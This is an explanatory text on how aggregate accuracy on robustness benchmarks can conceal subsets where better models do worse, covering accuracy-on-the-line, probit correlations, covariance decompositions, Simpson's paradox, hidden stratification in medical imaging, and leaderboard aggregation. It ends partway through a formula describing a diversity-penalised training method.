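# Finding the parts of a benchmark where robustness fails behind a good average

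## Robustness benchmarks and the quantities measured on them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, X-rays or online comments, into a fixed set of classes. Developers train it on examples with known correct classes (labels), then measure its accuracy, the share of new examples it classifies correctly. In the ordinary test, the new examples come from the same sources as the training data. A robustness benchmark adds a harder test on data from a source not used in training, such as another hospital, camera or drawing style. Benchmarks usually report one accuracy figure for the whole new source. That figure can rise from one model to the next while accuracy falls on a large part of the data. Several methods can find that part, and they all start from a few measured quantities.

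### Camera traps in the American Southwest

Ecologists monitor wild animals with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used camera-trap photographs to study how well classifiers work in new locations, because the background hardly changes between pictures and no photographer chooses the framing. They trained a classifier on photographs from ten locations, then tested it on photographs taken on other days at those ten and on photographs from nine new locations. On images containing an animal, its error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in both tests, so it probably does not explain the gap.

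The pictures are difficult. *WildIng* (2026), which still uses the dataset, mentions poor light at night, motion blur, vegetation blocking the view, and animals so close to the lens that their proportions look wrong.

Most later work uses a smaller version, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, describe as 24,788 images of ten kinds of animal from four locations with the code names L100, L38, L43 and L46. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, train on L100, L38 and L43 and keep L46 for testing. The photographs then fall into three piles:

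- training data, from L100, L38 and L43;
- in-distribution (ID) test data, from the same three cameras but held back from training;
- out-of-distribution (OOD) test data, the 6,122 photographs from L46.

A model's ID accuracy is its accuracy on held-out images from the training cameras, and its OOD accuracy is its accuracy on images from L46. The difficulty of the OOD test depends a good deal on which camera the training set leaves out. With ordinary training on the other three locations, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz obtained 57.9% accuracy at L43 but 37.6% at L46.

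### The other datasets

Two collections supply most of the data in this field. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed is a software testbed with seven image datasets. Each dataset consists of several "domains", such as camera locations or drawing styles, and the experimenter trains on all but one domain and tests on the one left out. For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worked with specialists in each application to collect ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as tissue slides from a new hospital or satellite images from a later year. They kept only datasets on which the shift causes a substantial loss of accuracy, so WILDS can't be used to estimate how often shifts do harm.

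Salaudeen and colleagues used three datasets from DomainBed, two from WILDS, and a chest X-ray task of their own. Camelyon has two OOD sets, so there are seven pairs of ID and OOD data in total.

| Dataset | Task | Sources used for training | OOD source | OOD examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | Name the animal (10 classes) | Cameras L100, L38, L43 | Camera L46 | 6,122 |
| PACS | Name the object (7 classes) | Photographs, art paintings, cartoons | Sketches | 3,929 |
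| VLCS | Name the object (5 classes) | Caltech101, SUN09, VOC2007 | LabelMe | 2,656 |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | Tumour or normal tissue | Hospitals other than 4 and 5 | Hospital 4 | 129,838 |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | Tumour or normal tissue | Hospitals other than 4 and 5 | Hospital 5 | 146,722 |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not toxic | Online comments | Comments with a different mix of identity groups | 52,823 |
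| Chest X-rays | "Finding" or "No Finding" | CheXpert, ChestXray8, PadChest, VinDr-CXR | MIMIC-CXR | 71,433 |

PACS tests whether a model trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons of dogs and guitars can recognise them in sketches. VLCS pools four older collections of ordinary photographs, each selected in a different way. Camelyon's inputs are small square patches from scanned lymph-node slides of breast cancer patients, and the slides come from five hospitals that stain and scan tissue differently. In the X-ray task, "Finding" means that the image shows at least one condition from a fixed list. MIMIC-CXR comes from a single institution with its own equipment and clinical routine.

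CivilComments fits the scheme less well than the rest. Its domains are eight identity groups that a comment may mention (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black, White). Koh and colleagues classify it as "subpopulation shift", where every group occurs in the training data and only the proportions change, rather than "domain generalization", where the test data come from a source absent from training. Salaudeen and colleagues still use the shifted mix as their OOD set.

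### Spurious correlations

Why should a change of camera matter so much, if a bobcat remains a bobcat? Beery and colleagues give a well-known illustration with cows. They ran a commercial image tagger on a cow in an alpine pasture, and it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. On a picture of cows at a beach, its five most confident tags included water, beach and seashore, but no cow. The natural explanation is that cows in ordinary photographs mostly stand on grass, so a system trained on such photographs can do well by treating grass as evidence of a cow. (A few photographs illustrate this and cannot prove it; nobody looked inside the tagger.)

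A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that raises ID accuracy but lowers accuracy where the link does not hold. Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the pair of data sources. Grass, for example, is still a good clue if the new camera also overlooks a pasture, but it is spurious if the camera overlooks a beach.

Koh and colleagues include the text dataset CivilComments because earlier research had found that toxicity classifiers associated the mere mention of certain groups with abuse, and so could label a harmless comment toxic for naming one. Researchers deliberately built a similar problem into Coloured MNIST, one of the DomainBed datasets, in which handwritten digits appear in red or blue. The digit's shape has a correlation of 0.75 with the label in every domain, while the colour's correlation is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.9 depending on the domain. A model trained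 only on the domain where the colour's correlation is 0.9 benefits from relying on colour there, but performs worse because of it where the correlation is 0.1.

### The correctness matrix

To study such failures across many models one needs a record of who got what right. The correctness matrix is a table with one row per model and one column per example, holding 1 where the model is right and 0 where it is wrong. Three invented models on five invented photographs are enough to show the idea:

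| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Photo 5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60% |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |

Accuracy is the average of a row. If the matrix is Z, with entry Z_ij for model i and example j, and there are d examples, then

$$\text{acc}_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} Z_{ij}.$$

Models A and B have the same accuracy but get different results on photos 3 and 5, a difference the average hides. Averaging down a column gives the share of models that get a photo right, a rough measure of how easy the photo is. Averaging a row over only some of the columns gives the model's accuracy on that part of the data.

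The real tables are much larger. For Terra Incognita, Salaudeen and colleagues trained 2,980 models. With 6,122 photographs from L46, the table has about 18 million entries. The models range from AlexNet, a 2012 network design, to recent vision transformers, and they differ in starting weights and training settings.

### The probit transform

Each model now has an ID accuracy and an OOD accuracy, and it's natural to plot one against the other and look for a line. Raw accuracies are awkward for this because they cannot go below 0 or above 1. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) points out that a bounded quantity can follow a straight line only over a limited range.

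Their remedy is the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It maps an accuracy p to the point on the horizontal axis that has a share p of the area under that distribution's bell curve to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 99% becomes 2.33. Accuracies below 50% become negative, so the 37.6% at L46 becomes about −0.32. The transform stretches the scale near its ends, so going from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, covers about as much distance as going from 50% to 60%.

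Suppose a model's transformed OOD accuracy is always its transformed ID accuracy minus 1. Then models with ID accuracies of 50%, 70%, 90% and 99% have OOD accuracies of about 16%, 32%, 61% and 91%. On the raw scale, these points curve sharply upwards: going from 50% to 70% ID accuracy adds about 16 points of OOD accuracy, while going from 90% to 99% adds about 30. After the transform, the points lie exactly on a line. Miller and colleagues report that the trends in their real data are also much straighter on the transformed scale.

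Accuracies of exactly 0 and 1 go to minus and plus infinity, so Salaudeen and colleagues clip the values. This rarely matters with thousands of test images, but a model can easily get every image wrong in a set of ten.

### Pearson and Spearman correlation

The Pearson correlation says how closely a set of points follows a straight line. Write x for a model's transformed ID accuracy, y for its transformed OOD accuracy, and x̄ and ȳ for the averages over all models. Then

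$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}.$$

The Pearson correlation runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the models' ranks instead of their values, so it depends only on how closely the two orderings agree.

A single outlier can make the Pearson and Spearman correlations differ widely. Take four invented models with ID accuracies of 84%, 86%, 88% and 90% and OOD accuracies of 66%, 62%, 58% and 54%. OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, so Spearman is exactly −1 and Pearson is very nearly −1. Now add a fifth model whose training went badly, with 16% ID and 7% OOD accuracy. Pearson jumps to 0.97 because the four good models are close together compared with their distance from the fifth, so the fifth determines the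 direction of the line. Spearman rises only to 0.

Pearson and Spearman correlations also differ on some real benchmarks. Over the whole OOD set, Salaudeen and colleagues find a Pearson correlation of 0.89 and a Spearman correlation of 0.60 for Terra Incognita, and 0.80 and 0.48 for Camelyon's hospital 5. On the chest X-rays, the two hardly differ (0.85 and 0.84). The gaps on Terra Incognita and Camelyon could come from a few very weak models, or from a large group of models with nearly equal accuracies, whose exact order is mostly chance. The correlations alone aren't enough to tell which, so it is safest to look at both measures, and preferably at the scatter plot too.

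### Accuracy on the line and on the inverse line

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and tested each on an ID and an OOD set. On many pairs of datasets, models with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy, and the relationship was close to a straight line after the probit transform. This pattern is called accuracy on the line. Between CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and CIFAR-10.2, a later re-collection of it, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation (R², here the square of the Pearson correlation). On iWildCam, a camera-trap dataset in WILDS, R² was lower, at 88.1% for models first trained on a large general image collection and 53.6% for those trained from scratch.

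A model can be on the line and still do poorly on the new source. In the invented example above, every model is exactly on the line, yet a model with 90% ID accuracy gets only 61% on the new source. The pattern describes how models compare with each other and doesn't determine how much accuracy they lose.

Accuracy on the inverse line is the opposite pattern, in which models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses its title as a name for the same pattern and shows that noisy data together with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to cause it. Spurious correlations can also cause it fairly directly. If the models with the highest ID accuracy achieved it by relying more on the background, they will also lose the most accuracy where the background is misleading.

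Salaudeen and colleagues write both patterns as one condition. For some slope a and some small tolerance ε, every model f must satisfy

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{ID}(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{OOD}(f))\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

A positive a gives accuracy on the line, and a negative a gives accuracy on the inverse line. The experiments use a simpler rule: a Pearson correlation above 0.3 counts as accuracy on the line, one below −0.3 counts as accuracy on the inverse line, and anything between counts as weak. This threshold is loose. A correlation of 0.3 corresponds to an R² of 0.09, so a cloud of points with a slight tilt gets the same label as the CIFAR-10 results. For results near a cut-off, the correlation itself matters more than the label.

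### Two questions to ask of a benchmark

Someone about to deploy a classifier needs to know where it fails. The zeros in its row of the correctness matrix mark every failure on the test set, and the remaining task is to find what the failed examples have in common. If the goal is instead to choose between models, or to learn whether a better model would fix the failures, the question is where better models do worse. Answering it requires many models together with their ID accuracies, and OODSelect, the search method of Salaudeen and colleagues, is designed for this question. A photograph that every model gets wrong matters a great deal to anyone deploying one of them, but its column is all zeros, so it can't be used on its own to tell whether better models do worse.

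## How an average over examples can conceal or reverse a trend

Better models can do worse on most of a new data source and still have higher accuracy on the source as a whole. We can work out when this happens with a few lines of algebra, using only the fact that a model's OOD accuracy is an average over examples.

### The covariance identity

Split the OOD examples into parts that don't overlap, such as the daytime and night-time photographs from camera L46. Let w_k be the share of the examples that fall in part k, so that the shares add up to 1, and let y_ik be the accuracy of model i on part k. The accuracy of model i on the whole OOD set is then

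$$y_i = \sum_k w_k \, y_{ik}.$$

Write x_i for the model's ID accuracy. Here x and y are plain accuracies, without the probit transform. Over n models, their covariance is

$$\text{Cov}(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y}).$$

This is the top half of the Pearson formula divided by the number of models, and it always has the same sign as the Pearson correlation. Now put the first formula into the second. Both y_i and its average over models are weighted sums with the same weights, so the weights come out in front:

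$$\text{Cov}(x,y) = \sum_k w_k \, \text{Cov}(x,y_k).$$

The covariance between ID and OOD accuracy on the whole set is the average of the covariances on its parts, weighted by each part's share of the data. Dividing by the variance of ID accuracy gives the same rule for slopes. The slope is the change in OOD accuracy, in points, for each extra point of ID accuracy on the best-fitting line.

Correlations don't average this simply. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, so if s is the standard deviation of the models' accuracies on the whole OOD set and s_k their standard deviation on part k, then

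$$r = \sum_k w_k \, \frac{s_k}{s} \, r_k.$$

A part counts for more than its share of the data when the models' scores on it differ widely, and hardly counts at all when they all score about the same.

Salaudeen and colleagues compute their correlations after the probit transform, where the overall value is only approximately the weighted average of the subset values. A model with 84% accuracy on three quarters of the data and 30% on the rest has an overall accuracy of 70.5%, which the transform turns into 0.54. Transforming the two accuracies before taking the weighted average gives 0.61. The trend usually has the same sign on both scales, but the sign can differ when the trend is weak or a few models have extreme accuracies.

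### Five models

Here are five invented models, tested on an OOD set with two parts:

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD, first part (75% of the data) | OOD, second part (25%) | OOD, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 84% | 30% | 70.5% |
| B | 75% | 83% | 42% | 72.75% |
| C | 80% | 82% | 54% | 75% |
| D | 85% | 81% | 66% | 77.25% |
| E | 90% | 80% | 78% | 79.5% |

On all the data, OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy and the correlation is exactly +1, but on three quarters of the data the correlation is exactly −1. (After the probit transform, the two values are still above 0.99 and below −0.99.) The overall trend is positive because the slope on the remaining quarter is positive and twelve times as steep. For each extra point of ID accuracy, OOD accuracy falls by 0.2 points on those three quarters and rises by 2.4 points on the remaining quarter. The slope on all the data is therefore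 0.75 × (−0.2) + 0.25 × 2.4 = 0.45.

From the weakest model to the strongest, accuracy falls by 4 points on the first part, where the correlation is −1, and rises by 48 points on the second. If all errors are equally serious, model E is clearly the one to use. A correlation gives the direction of a trend and how closely the models follow it, but not how much accuracy changes. Measuring that requires the slope or the accuracies themselves.

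This matters when reading claims about "best" and "worst" models. In an MIT news article, Jarvis, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the OODSelect researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi says that the best model on average could be the worst for 6–75% of the new data. Model E fits that description. It is the worst of the five on 75% of the data, and it is still right there four times out of five. (A moderately negative correlation doesn't even establish that the best model comes last, only that models tend to be ordered that way.)

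Better models do worse on the part where every model's score looks fine, so someone searching the table for weak spots would probably pick the second part instead, where model A gets only 30%. A better model helps most on that second part.

A concealed fall can only be so large if the strongest model still does at least as well overall as the weakest. If the falling part makes up a share w of the data, then w times the fall cannot exceed (1 − w) times the rise on the remaining data, and no rise can exceed 100 points. When the falling part is three quarters of the data, the fall from weakest to strongest is therefore at most 33 points. When it is half of the data or less, this reasoning sets no limit on the fall.

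The trend on the whole set also depends on how many examples of each kind the benchmark contains. If the first part made up 95% of the data instead of 75%, the same five models would go from 81.3% down to 79.9%, and the benchmark would show accuracy on the inverse line. The trend reverses when the first part's share reaches about 92%.

### Simpson's paradox

The total for the five models conceals their trend on the first part. Simpson's paradox is a more drastic effect, in which every subgroup shows one trend and the total shows the opposite one. The five models are not an example of it, because their trend on the second part matches the total.

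No set of models tested on the same examples can produce the full paradox in plain accuracy. If the covariance is negative on every part, the overall covariance is also negative, because it is a weighted average of those covariances. Likewise, a model that is more accurate than another on every part is more accurate overall, because both totals use the same weights.

An average can reverse a result that holds in every group only if the groups' weights differ between the things being compared. In a well-known comparison of two kidney-stone treatments, treatment A succeeded more often than treatment B on small stones (93% against 87%) and on large stones (73% against 69%), but less often overall (78% against 83%). This happened because doctors had used A mostly on large stones, which are harder to treat, and B mostly on small ones.

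The most famous example comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The statistics textbook by Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), excerpted as *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, gives the figures for the six largest departments:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
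| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| Total | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

The overall admission rate is 15 points higher for men than for women. Yet women have the higher rate in four of the six departments, and they trail by only 3 or 4 points in the other two. Men lead overall because 51% of them, but only 7% of the women, applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants.

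To remove the effect of men and women applying to different departments, Freedman and colleagues weight both sexes' admission rates by each department's share of all 4,526 applicants. The men's average then becomes 39% and the women's 43%, which reverses the original gap. It is unclear how much the new 4-point gap means, because it comes almost entirely from department A, where only 108 women applied. Without that department, both averages are about 33%. Berkeley is also an imperfect case of Simpson's paradox, because men had the higher admission rate in departments C and E, as they did overall.

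Some authors use the name "Simpson's paradox" more loosely, to include cases where an average conceals an effect without reversing it. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines whether reducing a language model's bias on one attribute makes it more biased on others. The pooled results show no such spillover, but separating the test questions by context reveals significant deterioration on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper describes this concealment as Simpson's paradox.

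### AI systems scored on different prompts

In a benchmark with a fixed list of questions, each kind of question has the same weight in every system's average. The weights can differ when each system is scored on the questions its own users asked. In an invented example, one assistant answers 90% of everyday questions and 50% of programming questions correctly, and a second answers 85% and 40%. If programming makes up 70% of the first assistant's questions but only 20% of the second's, the first scores 62% overall and the second 76%, even though the first is better at both kinds of question.

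Public leaderboards based on votes are open to this problem in principle. On Arena (formerly LMArena and Chatbot Arena), a user types any prompt, sees answers from two language models and picks the better one. The platform uses the votes to rank the systems with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a score. The difference between two scores determines how likely one system is to beat the other. Arena corrects for some pairs of systems being compared more often than others, but that correction doesn't equalise the languages or topics of the prompts on which they are compared.

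Researchers have so far documented that Arena's overall ranking conceals trends, but not that it fully reverses them. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 votes on 52 language models in 116 languages. They fitted one ranking to all votes and separate rankings to groups of votes, for example by language or language family. The top five models in the overall ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average in the rankings for single language families. One of them, Grok-4, came last of the 52 models in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew.

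Cancelling votes are weaker evidence that users' tastes differ than they look. The paper stresses that most decisive votes (nearly two thirds in one passage, 72% in another) cancel against an opposite vote on the same pair of models. Votes on two equally good models would cancel even if all users had the same taste, and Arena deliberately pairs models of similar rank. The separate rankings are also partly due to chance, since the smallest groups have only about 50 votes for up to 52 models. The comparison with random groups of votes is more convincing, because rankings by language spread the models much further apart than rankings of random groups do. Chance alone would not explain that difference if the groups were of similar size.

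In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to read a prompt and output a Bradley-Terry score for each system on that prompt. They then built a router that forwards each prompt to the system with the best predicted score, and it took first place on Chatbot Arena in January 2025. If one system had been best for every kind of prompt, the router could at most have equalled it, so the differences between prompts are real and large enough to be useful. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) provides an interface in which people weight the kinds of prompts that matter to them and see how the ranking changes.

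A change in the mix of examples can also explain part of the accuracy that a single model loses between two test sets. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, studied CIFAR-10 and three related image collections. They trained a group of networks and gave each test image a "confusion score", which requires no labels and is high when the networks' averaged predictions are spread over many classes. The mean score was 0.36 on the ordinary test set, where accuracy was 83%, and between 0.54 and 0.64 on the three new ones, where accuracy was between 57% and 71%. Much of the loss came from the new collections having more confusing images, so lower overall accuracy doesn't have to mean that a model has become equally worse on every kind of image.

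### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

In one medical example, the average concealed the part of the data that mattered most. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a neural network trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients.

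A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no chest drain. The team then recorded whether a drain was visible in each pneumothorax case in the test set. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a random image with the condition a higher score than a random image without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Of the network's positive predictions, 90% were correct in the group with drains and 60% in the group without.

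Of the pneumothorax cases in the test set, 80% had a drain, so the total mostly measured how well the network recognised patients whom doctors had already treated. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, and finding one is presumably why a hospital would want such a system. The weights in an average count images, whereas the harm from a missed case is concentrated in the smaller group. (The three AUCs don't combine quite as one would expect. If all of them used the same images without pneumothorax for comparison, the weighted average would be 0.91 rather than 0.87, so the comparison images probably differed.)

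Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, meaning that a class contains unlabelled subgroups on which performance may differ. They also found it where there was no obvious shortcut. A network for detecting hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of all fractures, but only 90.0% of subtle fractures and 91.1% of "cervical" fractures, which are at the neck of the thigh bone. These groups were small. The test set had 38 subtle fractures, of which the network missed about four, but the difference from the overall rate was statistically significant.

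In a third dataset, of bones and joints, the AUC for detecting abnormal images was 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Only 60% of the images in which a radiologist saw degenerative disease were labeled "abnormal", so labeling errors may partly explain the low score.

The usual precaution in medical imaging is to report results separately by recorded attributes such as age or sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this cannot reveal a subgroup that depends on something nobody recorded. The drains in CXR14 were unrecorded until a radiologist labelled them. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that many training methods meant to protect weak subgroups need to know the subgroups, or at least approximate them, in advance.

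Each of these results comes from a single model, so they don't show whether a stronger model would do better or worse on the weak subgroup. A stronger model might detect more untreated cases, or it might score higher overall because it recognises drains more reliably.

### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, studied "emergent abilities", tasks on which language models barely improve over a large range of training compute (the number of calculations used in training) and then improve sharply. One such task is MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions on school, university and professional subjects. Wu and Lo tested 56 models on it and asked whether performance was flat on every kind of question before the sharp improvement.

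They used a score based on confidence instead of counting right and wrong answers. The score on a question is −(1 − p)², where p is the probability that a model assigns to the correct option after the probabilities of the listed options are rescaled to add up to 1. The score ranges from −1 to 0, and a model that assigns equal probability to four options gets −0.56. They averaged each question's score over all models below the point where the sharp improvement begins, sorted the questions by this average and divided them into ten equal groups.

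On the easiest questions, performance first improved with compute, then worsened, then improved again. On the hardest, it first worsened and then improved. In the smaller models the two trends roughly cancelled, so the total stayed flat. The total began to rise sharply at about the point where performance on the easiest questions started improving again and both groups were rising. The covariance identity applies here too, with training compute in place of ID accuracy and a weight of one tenth for each group.

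Wu and Lo suggest that larger models can do worse on some hard questions because those questions contain a distraction that only a somewhat capable model falls for. One question asks where heat *doesn't* flow from, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct option is "cold to hot without external energy", but the small models gave it an average probability of 18%, against 29% for "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct without the "doesn't". A model that ignored the question would give each option about 25%.

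One weakness of this evidence is that Wu and Lo sorted the questions using the same small models whose trends they then plotted. Suppose small models only guess, and the larger ones among them guess more confidently. Sorting would then put questions the models happened to guess right in the easy group and those they guessed wrong in the hard group. The two groups' trend lines would move apart as models grew, even if no question was misleading. A fairer test would use half of the small models to sort the questions and the other half to plot the trends, provided the two halves don't make the same guesses.

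The result also depends on the measure and the task. With plain accuracy, the easiest group still rises, falls and rises again, but the hardest groups drop to nearly zero and do not clearly recover. Five tasks from another test collection, BIG-bench, show opposite trends of varying strength. Wu and Lo found no such pattern on ARC and HellaSwag, two tests where performance improves steadily with compute.

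Wu and Lo also tried to use the split for forecasting. Using only models from before the sharp improvement, they fitted one curve to the easiest third of the questions and another to the hardest third, averaged the two curves and converted the result into accuracy. This method predicted the later rise on MMLU, while a standard S-shaped curve fitted to total accuracy did not. The result is less impressive than a true forecast because they chose the shapes of the curves after seeing the pattern, and some curves with more flexible shapes predicted badly.

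## What the trend over a whole benchmark has been taken to show

Many researchers took the accuracy-on-the-line findings to mean that a model's accuracy on a new source follows from its ID accuracy, so developers can make classifiers more robust simply by improving ID accuracy. Some also concluded that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. Later studies found that the relationship depends on which models one compares, errors in the training labels, and how the new source differs from the old one.

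### The case for the line

The first linear trends came from attempts to repeat existing benchmarks. Several teams built a new test set for a well-known dataset, such as CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, by following its original procedure. Models were less accurate on the new images, but their old and new accuracies were almost perfectly correlated. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) found that ImageNet models also follow a linear trend on data that differ more from the original, such as two sets of video frames and ObjectNet, whose photographs show household objects in unusual positions.

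Miller and colleagues extended the finding to more kinds of data and models. Besides the results for CIFAR-10.2 and iWildCam, they obtained these fits after the probit transform:

| Training data | New source | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, another re-collection | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
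| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a re-collection | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 (worst region) | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-rendered objects | The same objects with other lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |

They also tried to move CIFAR-10 models off the line by changing the size of the networks, stopping training at different times, and training on random samples of between 1% and 80% of the data. Each change moved models along the same line, with an R² of 0.99, and none produced a model clearly above it.

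Older theory had only bounded the gap between ID and OOD accuracy by some distance between the two data sources. Such a bound allows any OOD accuracy within a band, so it can't explain why the models form a line inside the band.

To see how a line could arise, Miller and colleagues analysed a simple case with two classes. Each input is a list of m numbers, and the classes form two round clouds of points with spread σ, centred at μ and −μ. In the new source, the spread becomes γσ and μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction. For a classifier that separates the classes with a flat boundary through the origin, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

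$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{OOD}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{ID})\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{m}}.$$

The right-hand side shrinks as m grows, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to the classifier's direction. All classifiers then lie close to a line with slope α/γ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, for example, a model with 90% ID accuracy gets about 82% on the new source.

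The theorem requires that the direction of the shift doesn't depend on the classifier. Miller and colleagues point out that the relationship can be highly non-linear if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction. A failed shortcut causes a similar problem without an adversary. If models learned to rely on grass or chest drains, and these no longer predict the label in data from a new source, then the data has shifted in the direction that the models use.

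### From the line to a claim about shortcuts

Miller and colleagues concluded that improving in-distribution performance "reliably improves out-of-distribution performance as well". They added that it was unclear whether this is the only way to do so, or even the best one.

Salaudeen and colleagues write that when OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy, people frequently take this to mean that harmful spurious correlations are uncommon, or at least unimportant. The reasoning is that harmful shortcuts should make OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rises. Their work on OODSelect argues against this interpretation.

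Other results seemed to agree. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) discusses a large study in which Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned many networks on many datasets. They did not always find a linear trend, but they never saw more accurate models become less robust by overfitting to spurious features. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz implemented nine training algorithms in DomainBed and found that ordinary training, done carefully, matched the state of the art on all seven datasets. If shortcuts did serious harm on these datasets, one would expect methods designed to avoid them to do better.

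Mania and Sra's explanation for the lines makes the inference easier to judge. They assume that an example is about as likely to occur in one source as in the other, and that a weaker model rarely gets right what a stronger model gets wrong. The second assumption, which concerns the correctness matrix, rules out almost by definition a large group of examples on which better models do worse. A close fit over the whole dataset is weaker evidence for this assumption than it may seem, because the fit depends only on the models' overall accuracies.

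### One dataset, several trends

Miller and colleagues themselves reported exceptions. On Camelyon, a tissue-slide dataset, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images also weakened the linear fit, to an R² of 0.44. Giving the noise the same covariance as the images, so that neighbouring pixels varied together, raised R² to 0.93.

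Other researchers found different patterns on Camelyon. Wenzel and colleagues' models formed a vertical line, with nearly equal ID accuracies and very different OOD accuracies. The 944 models that Salaudeen and colleagues trained followed a rising trend on hospital 5. Teney and colleagues found a falling trend. The trend therefore depends on both the dataset and the collection of models, and using a different collection can change its sign.

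The trend also depends on what a model learned from. Miller and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet on CIFAR-10 and its re-collection, without further training. These networks formed a separate line, closer to equal accuracy on both sets. In *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024), Shi, Gare and colleagues compared 36 vision models trained on ImageNet's labels with 39 vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. ImageNet was the ID set, and five variants of it, including sketches and other renditions, were the OOD sets. The vision-language models often did better on the variants despite similar or lower ImageNet accuracy, so ID accuracy alone couldn't explain the difference in OOD accuracy between the two groups.

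For vision-language models, however, ImageNet isn't really in-distribution, since they learned from other data and nobody knows how much of it resembles the variants. The result is a reason not to rank differently trained models by a single in-distribution score, but it doesn't establish that shortcuts caused the difference.

### Models that earlier studies left out

Teney and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had missed falling trends because the models they tested were too similar. Different network designs can learn much the same features, so testing many designs doesn't guarantee much variety in behaviour.

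For Camelyon they started from ten copies of one network design, DenseNet-121, which the dataset's creators had trained from different random starting points. They kept everything except the last layer fixed and retrained that layer with ten random seeds, for between one and ten epochs (passes through the training data). This gave 1,000 models. They then repeated the retraining with a method that trains 24 copies of the last layer at once and penalises them for relying on the same features:

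$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{h}\sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot \nabla_h g_j(h).$$

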